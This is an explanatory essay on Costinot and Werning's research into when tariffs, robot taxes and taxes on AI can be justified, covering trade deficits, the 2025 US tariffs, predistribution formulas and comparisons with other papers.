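One of the targeting principle's two limits is that a government may not have good enough domestic tools. If it could tax every good and every type of worker separately, it could redistribute income without taxing trade. Real governments rely mostly on income taxes, so a tariff might help redistribute income by changing wages before tax. But Costinot and Werning estimate that this justifies a tariff of only 0.07% on Chinese goods.

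The other limit is that some problems originate abroad. The United States can tax its own carbon emissions but not those of a ranch in Brazil, so a tariff on beef is the most direct tool it has. If foreigners emit carbon only in making what Americans consume, the tariff should equal the harm per ton of carbon times the tons of carbon emitted in making each import. But a tariff will usually change what the rancher does only if it changes the price he receives. If foreign prices don't respond to tariffs, the climate argument for them mostly fails, as does the terms-of-trade argument.

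### Whether tariffs shrink trade deficits

Costinot and Werning don't think a trade deficit justifies a tariff, but they have studied whether a tariff would reduce one, which many economists doubt. A country runs a deficit when it spends more than it earns, and a permanent tariff gives people no obvious reason to save. Lerner symmetry implies that a tariff discourages exports as well as imports.

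Costinot and Werning (2025), in *How Tariffs Affect Trade Deficits*, found a reason why a tariff might reduce a trade deficit. They assumed a small country that runs a deficit in one period and repays in the next, with no investment, fixed world prices and the same tariff in both periods. The country can consume more by importing more or exporting less. Suppose that to consume an extra $100, it imports $70 more and exports $30 less during the deficit, but imports $50 more and exports $50 less during repayment. A 10% tariff then adds $7 to the cost of the extra consumption during the deficit but only $5 during repayment. People therefore put off some of their spending, and the deficit shrinks.

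Costinot and Werning proved that, starting from free trade, a small tariff reduces the deficit if and only if extra consumption relies more on imports in the deficit period. If it relies on imports equally in both periods, the tariff has no effect on the deficit. They expect the reliance to differ, because a country that spends more starts importing goods it used to make for itself and runs out of exports to divert to its own consumers.

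In one simulation, a 60% tariff cut the deficit from 6% of GDP to about 4%. The result depends heavily on how readily goods switch between being imported, exported and not traded, and Costinot and Werning know of no direct estimates of the split between imports and exports. Politicians who expect tariffs to reduce deficits may therefore be right about the direction of the effect, but Costinot and Werning conclude that governments "should not" use tariffs for this purpose.

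### The American tariffs

In a November 2024 essay, Stephen Miran, who later became head of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, cited Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare's research in support of high tariffs. The two economists opposed such tariffs the following January in *Le Monde*, in *'A very bad idea'* (Rodriguez-Clare and Costinot, 2025). According to MIT News, they wrote that tariffs should play "at best an auxiliary role" in economic policy and that raising them would most likely start a global trade war. Miran was drawing on a real result, since a large country can gain from a tariff if foreign prices fall and nobody retaliates, but the two sides disagree about whether those conditions hold.

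President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs of 2 April 2025 had a weaker basis, because the administration calculated them from the US trade deficit with each country, which appears in none of Costinot and Werning's formulas. In a chapter for a 2025 CEPR book, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare called these tariffs "textbook policy lunacy". They also argued that "free trade forever and always" should not be economists' only message to the public, because governments often lack better tools.

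The best evidence on the terms-of-trade argument comes from studies of who paid the 2018 tariffs. Two teams, one led by Mary Amiti and the other by Pablo Fajgelbaum, compared goods that the tariffs hit with goods they didn't. They found no significant difference over the following months in the prices foreign exporters received, so American buyers seemed to pay almost the whole tax. If a 10% cut in imports of a good lowered its foreign price by 16%, these studies should have found a large difference.

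They don't prove that the best tariff is zero. The tariffs might have strengthened the dollar and raised American wages relative to foreign ones, making all US exports more expensive relative to all imports. Foreigners would then have paid part of the cost, but comparing imported goods with one another would not have revealed it.

Retaliation makes a gain less likely. Costinot and Werning argue that it doesn't invalidate their formula, because the formula uses the change in prices after other countries have responded. Suppose each doll Americans give up saves them $4, but China's response costs American exporters $5. The formula then gives a $1 subsidy on dolls. The argument is logically correct, but it means nobody can calculate the right tariff without predicting how foreign governments will respond. In the model by Fajgelbaum and colleagues, the 2018 tariffs gave the United States a tiny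 gain without retaliation and a small loss with it.

The tariffs also did not bring back factory jobs. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare cite research by David Autor and colleagues, who found no measurable rise in employment in areas that specialised in the protected industries, and clear job losses in areas exposed to retaliation, especially farming areas. One reason factory jobs did not return is that American manufacturers had to pay more for imported parts.

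Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare estimate that a much larger trade war would cost the US a few percent of GDP, but they worry more about losing international cooperation on war, poverty and climate change. They suggest that the trade war of the 1930s may have contributed indirectly to the Second World War. Such an effect could matter far more than the price effects, but this is a historical judgment that they can't test with their models.

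Costinot and Werning admit that many of the numbers in their formulas are hard to measure, and the effect of tariffs as broad as those of 2025 is among the hardest. When a tariff covers nearly all imports, economists have no untaxed group to compare with, and anything else that moves the dollar at the same time will make the tariff's effect harder to isolate. Estimates of how much of such a tariff foreigners pay will therefore still depend on models of the whole economy.

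## How heavily to tax robots and imports

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Costinot and Werning ask how heavily a government that cares about inequality should tax robots and imports. (The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.) Costinot and Werning revised their estimates after the first draft in 2018, but the taxes were small in both that draft and the 2022 draft, at a few percent for robots and close to zero for imports from China.

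### Why the tax might be zero

Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that a government with enough other taxes should not tax robots, however much it dislikes inequality. Suppose a robot can weld car doors for $10 an hour less than a human welder. A robot tax that keeps the welder in his job wastes that $10 an hour. If the government can instead tax the people who gain from the robot and top up welders' pay, it can let the factory use the robot, leave the welder just as well off, and still have $10 an hour to share out.

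An economy has production efficiency if it can't make more of one good without making less of another. Taxes on sales between firms, including a tax on robots, generally prevent production efficiency. Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman used the same reasoning in 1980 to argue for free trade.

The argument holds only if the government can set a separate tax rate for every kind of worker, but under an ordinary income tax a welder and a teacher who each earn $50,000 pay the same. In 1999 Hisahiro Naito used a model with high-skill and low-skill workers to show that a government limited to an income tax may do better by giving up some production efficiency.

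Suppose a cashier earns $20 an hour and works 40 hours a week, while an engineer earns $50 an hour. The engineer can earn the same $800 in 16 hours. If the government taxes high incomes too heavily, she will cut her hours and pay the cashier's tax, which limits how much the government can redistribute. If a robot tax raises the cashier's wage to $22 and lowers the engineer's to $48, the engineer needs more than 18 hours to match the cashier's pay. Cutting back is then less attractive, so the government can tax her a little more. A small robot tax wastes very little output, because it only deters firms from buying robots that were barely worth having.

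Costinot and Werning call this predistribution, because the government changes wages before tax instead of redistributing income after people earn it. Naito had shown that the best tax is generally not zero, and Costinot and Werning wanted to know how large it is.

### The formula

Someone choosing a tax that helps the poor at the expense of the rich normally has to decide how much more a dollar is worth to a poor person than to a rich one. In their April 2022 draft, Costinot and Werning avoid this by imagining that firms buy one more robot while the government adjusts the income tax to keep people at every point on the pay scale as well off as before. Since the distribution of well-being stays the same, they only need to count the change in government revenue.

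If a robot widens wage gaps, the income tax has to become steeper to undo this. People then work less and pay less tax. Suppose the robot costs $100,000 and income tax revenue falls by $4,280. The firm that buys the robot ignores this loss, so the government should charge the firm $4,280, or 4.28% of the robot's price. This is a Pigouvian tax in which the harm is lost revenue rather than pollution.

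To calculate the loss, Costinot and Werning divide workers into groups by pay, multiply four numbers for each group, and add up the results:

robot tax = sum of (marginal income tax rate) × (group's earnings / total spending on robots) × (labour supply term) × (% change in wage gaps from 1% more robots).

The marginal rate is the tax on an extra dollar of income. The labour supply term measures how much people's work responds to their pay. In the baseline, a 10% rise in pay leads people to work 5% more, which makes the term 0.5/(1 + 0.5), or 1/3.

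The wage figures come from an early version of *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020). Acemoglu and Restrepo compared local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007 to see whether wages and employment did worse in places whose industries were good candidates for robots. They identified these industries partly by how fast the same industries in Europe were adopting robots, to exclude causes specific to the United States. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers average US wages by 0.42%. Costinot and Werning needed the effects at different levels of pay. These are uneven, but on average, 10% more robots would widen a $10,000 wage gap to about $10,005.

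Take workers between the 70th and 80th percentiles of pay. They pay 21 cents of tax on an extra dollar. They earn 12% of all wages, and all wages together are 245 times spending on robots, so this group's wages are 29.4 times that spending. For them, 1% more robots widens the wage gap by 0.013%. The group therefore contributes

0.21 × 29.4 × 1/3 × 0.013 = 2.7%.

That is well over half of the 4.28% total. Multiplying economy-wide averages would give a different answer because tax rates, earnings and the effects of robots all vary along the pay scale.

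The calculation leaves out the top tenth of workers, who earn about 39% of all wages, because there were no estimates of how robots affected the wage gaps among them. If robots widened those gaps by the average amount, and these workers paid a marginal tax rate of 27%, the tax on robots would double to about 8.6%. The tax would still be far from steep, but the change would be larger than any in Costinot and Werning's own checks.

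The formula depends only on relative wages. If robots cut everybody's pay by 5%, the best tax would be zero, because the engineer would still need to work the same number of hours to match the cashier's pay.

### Estimates for robots and Chinese imports

In their September 2018 draft, Costinot and Werning reported a range of tax rates that depends on how strongly people's work responds to pay. They assumed that a 10% rise in pay leads people to work between 1% and 5% more. In 2022 they used the 5% figure as their baseline and varied other assumptions.

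| Draft | Tax on robots | Tariff on Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | 1% to 3.7% | 0.03% to 0.11% |
| April 2022, baseline | 4.28% | 0.07% |
| April 2022, other assumptions | 3.83% to 6.42% | 0.02% to 0.19% |

The 6.42% figure is based on the assumption that a pay rise makes people want more leisure as well as more money, and that the two effects cancel out. *Should we tax robots?*, an MIT News article from December 2022, still gave the 2018 ranges (Dizikes, 2022). In their 2026 article on trade taxes, Costinot and Werning use the 0.07% tariff and conclude that free trade "remains an excellent approximation" when redistribution is the only reason for a tariff.

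According to Costinot and Werning, the tariff is much smaller than the robot tax because a dollar spent on Chinese imports widens wage gaps less than a dollar spent on robots. On average, a 1% rise in either widens wage gaps by about the same amount, but the country spent about nine times as much on Chinese imports as on robots.

It can't be the whole reason, because the baseline tariff is about 60 times smaller than the robot tax. The wage estimates for Chinese imports, from a 2016 study by Denis Chetverikov and colleagues, are erratic. They show the wage gap widening sharply between the 85th and 90th percentiles and narrowing sharply between the 90th and 95th. In the formula, the widening would justify a tariff of about 1.4% and the narrowing a subsidy of about 1.1%, so they nearly cancel out. Such jumps look more like noise than a real effect of trade. When Costinot and Werning smoothed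 the estimates in two different ways, they got tariffs of 0.02% and 0.19%. The tariff is therefore probably small, but I wouldn't rely much on the exact figure of 0.07%.

### Why the tax could fall as robots spread

It seems natural to tax robots more as they become cheaper and inequality grows. Costinot and Werning built a simple economy in which the opposite happens. It has one consumer good and one kind of machine, and more machines always widen wage gaps. If the government sets the income tax as well as it can, the best tax on machines, t, satisfies

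t/(1 + t) = [A/(1 − A)] × [(1 − s)/s],

where s is the share of machines in the economy's total output. A is the labour supply term, times the effect of machines on wage gaps, times the marginal income tax rate that the government would choose if it couldn't tax machines. With a labour supply term of 1/3, an effect of 0.005 and a tax rate of 27%,

A = 1/3 × 0.005 × 0.27 = 0.00045.

The tax is about 2.3% if machines make up 2% of output. It falls to about 1.1% if their share is 4% and nothing else changes.

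Suppose total output is $10 trillion. When machines make up 2% of it, 1% more machines costs $2 billion and lowers income tax revenue by about $44 million, or 2.2% of the cost. When machines make up 4%, 1% more machines costs $4 billion but lowers revenue by roughly the same amount, so the loss per dollar is half as large. (The formula measures the tax as a share of the price including tax, and 2.2% of that price is 2.3% of the price before tax.)

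In the full model, inequality rises as machines become cheaper, and so does the best income tax rate. That higher rate would by itself raise the best tax on machines, but Costinot and Werning proved that other effects always outweigh it in their simple economy, so the tax on machines falls. Costinot told MIT News that the marginal robot "matters less and less for inequality". The proof doesn't cover economies in general, and the tax could rise if each new generation of machines widened wage gaps more than the last.

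### If the income tax can't change

These small taxes depend on the government also being able to set the income tax it wants. In the simple economy, Costinot and Werning tried every level of concern for the poor, from none to caring only about the poorest person. With the best income tax in place, the tax on machines ranged from 0% to 5.4%. When they fixed the income tax at 27%, the tax on machines ranged from an 11% subsidy to a 126% tax.

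A government that cares only about the poorest would want an income tax rate of about 63%. If it had to keep the rate at 27%, it would tax machines heavily to narrow wage gaps instead. A government that doesn't care about inequality would consider 27% too high and would subsidise machines to undo some of the redistribution.

This is a weak argument for a steep robot tax in a country whose legislature won't raise income taxes, because the gains from taxing machines without reforming the income tax were tiny compared with the gains from doing both. Machines made up only about 2% of output in the simulation, so taxing them did little to help the poor. The gains would probably be larger in an economy that spent much more on machines.

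### Other views on taxing robots

Bill Gates favours taxing robots. According to Dizikes, supporters argue that a stiff tax would encourage firms to keep workers and would replace the payroll taxes that the government loses when robots take workers' jobs. Werning said that people who want a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, argue that if the government taxes wages more heavily than machines, firms may automate jobs that people could do more cheaply. Suppose a worker costs a firm $100, including $25 of tax, and a machine costs $90, including $5 of tax. The firm buys the machine, even though without tax the worker would cost $75 and the machine $85. This argument doesn't depend on inequality, but it is compatible with Costinot and Werning's. If tax breaks already amount to a 5% subsidy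 on robots, the government would have to remove them before it could get to a tax of 4.28%.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, would tax robots now but not later. People who do routine jobs today chose them before robots became cheap, and a tax protects their wages. Once they retire, the best tax is zero, because younger workers will have chosen their occupations knowing about automation. In Costinot and Werning's simple economy, the tax falls but never reaches zero, because workers can't change their skills and machines always widen the wage gaps between them. The papers therefore differ mostly on how well people can prepare. Guerreiro and colleagues' assumption is reasonable for someone deciding whether to become a welder, but less convincing for a student choosing a profession today, who can't easily predict which jobs AI will be able to do in ten years.

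In *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026) model the US economy and find that the best long-run tax on robots is zero, because the harm from lower investment outweighs the benefits of redistribution.

All these proposals need a legal definition of a robot. Acemoglu and Restrepo count only machines that firms can reprogram for different tasks and that work without an operator, which excludes cranes and textile looms. That definition is fine for research, but a large tax based on it would give firms a reason to buy single-purpose machines instead. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites sceptics who think robot taxes are hard to define and administer. It also cites an evaluation of South Korea's decision to reduce a tax credit for investment in automation, as evidence that such reductions may be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

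### What the model leaves out

In Costinot and Werning's model, wages adjust until everyone who wants a job has one. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that each extra robot reduces US employment by about 3.3 workers. If these people would rather be working, the formula leaves out much of the harm. If a firm rents a robot for $100,000 a year and 3.3 people lose jobs in which they each paid $5,000 a year in income tax, the government loses $16,500 a year, or 16.5% of the robot's rent, not counting the workers' own losses. This rough example shows that unemployment could matter more than everything in the formula.

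The model also ignores which people are rich and which are poor. If a shipyard worker drops from the 60th percentile of pay to the 30th and somebody else takes his place, Costinot and Werning count no loss, because the distribution of income is the same. They defend this as a fair way to treat people, and it lets them use ordinary wage surveys without following individuals over time. But many people who worry about robots and imports have this kind of loss in mind, and Costinot saw it himself in Dunkirk.

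### From robots to AI

Costinot and Werning's formula would work for AI if economists could measure how AI changes wages at each level of pay. The 1990–2007 estimates for robots are a poor substitute because industrial robots mostly replaced people in routine manual work. Car makers used 38% of those robots. AI also does the work of programmers and analysts, who earn much more.

If AI narrows wage gaps across the pay scale, Costinot and Werning's formula gives a subsidy rather than a tax. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) cites evidence that AI, unlike earlier automation, seems to reduce inequality between routine and non-routine workers. But the paper finds that a tax on AI becomes optimal once cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, and suggests that this could happen soon. As in Naito's model, the tax is useful because it affects whether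 better-paid workers want to imitate others.

The tax should also depend on how much firms spend on the technology. If firms spend ten times as much on AI as they did on robots, and a 1% increase in AI has the same effect on wages as a 1% increase in robots, the tax on AI should be a tenth as large as the tax on robots.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider a future in which machines can do almost all work. While people are still the main consumers, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI services that households buy but not the AI or robots that firms use. Costinot and Werning recommend the reverse, because only firms' use of robots affects wages. The recommendations differ mainly because Korinek and Lockwood want to raise revenue. In their model, every worker's wage is a fixed multiple of the same base wage, so machines can't change wage gaps and predistribution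 is impossible.

If AI systems eventually use much of the economy's output themselves, Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI capital directly, at about 4% in a simple version of their model. Costinot and Werning's formula would not help by then, because the tax it gives falls towards zero as wages shrink relative to spending on machines and little income tax revenue is left to protect.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues for a tax on different grounds. When a firm replaces workers with AI, those workers have less to spend, and most of the lost sales fall on other firms. If there are ten equal firms and automating a task costs them $1,000 in total sales, the firm that automates loses only $100. The tax should therefore be $900, the amount the other firms lose. Costinot and Werning's model does not include this shortage of demand.

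Costinot's remarks on AI are brief. In the 2018 draft, he and Werning ask whether governments should tax robots more as AI makes them better and cheaper, and answer with the simple economy in which the tax falls. They also find that if a government can tax the use of a new technology, inequality gives it no further reason to discourage people from inventing one, a result they dropped from the 2022 draft. In 2026 they wrote that there are "potential reasons" to limit technological progress in some circumstances, citing AI as one example. The two statements are compatible because the 2018 result allows for limits on inventions that do other kinds of harm, and a government without the right taxes may have to use cruder policies.
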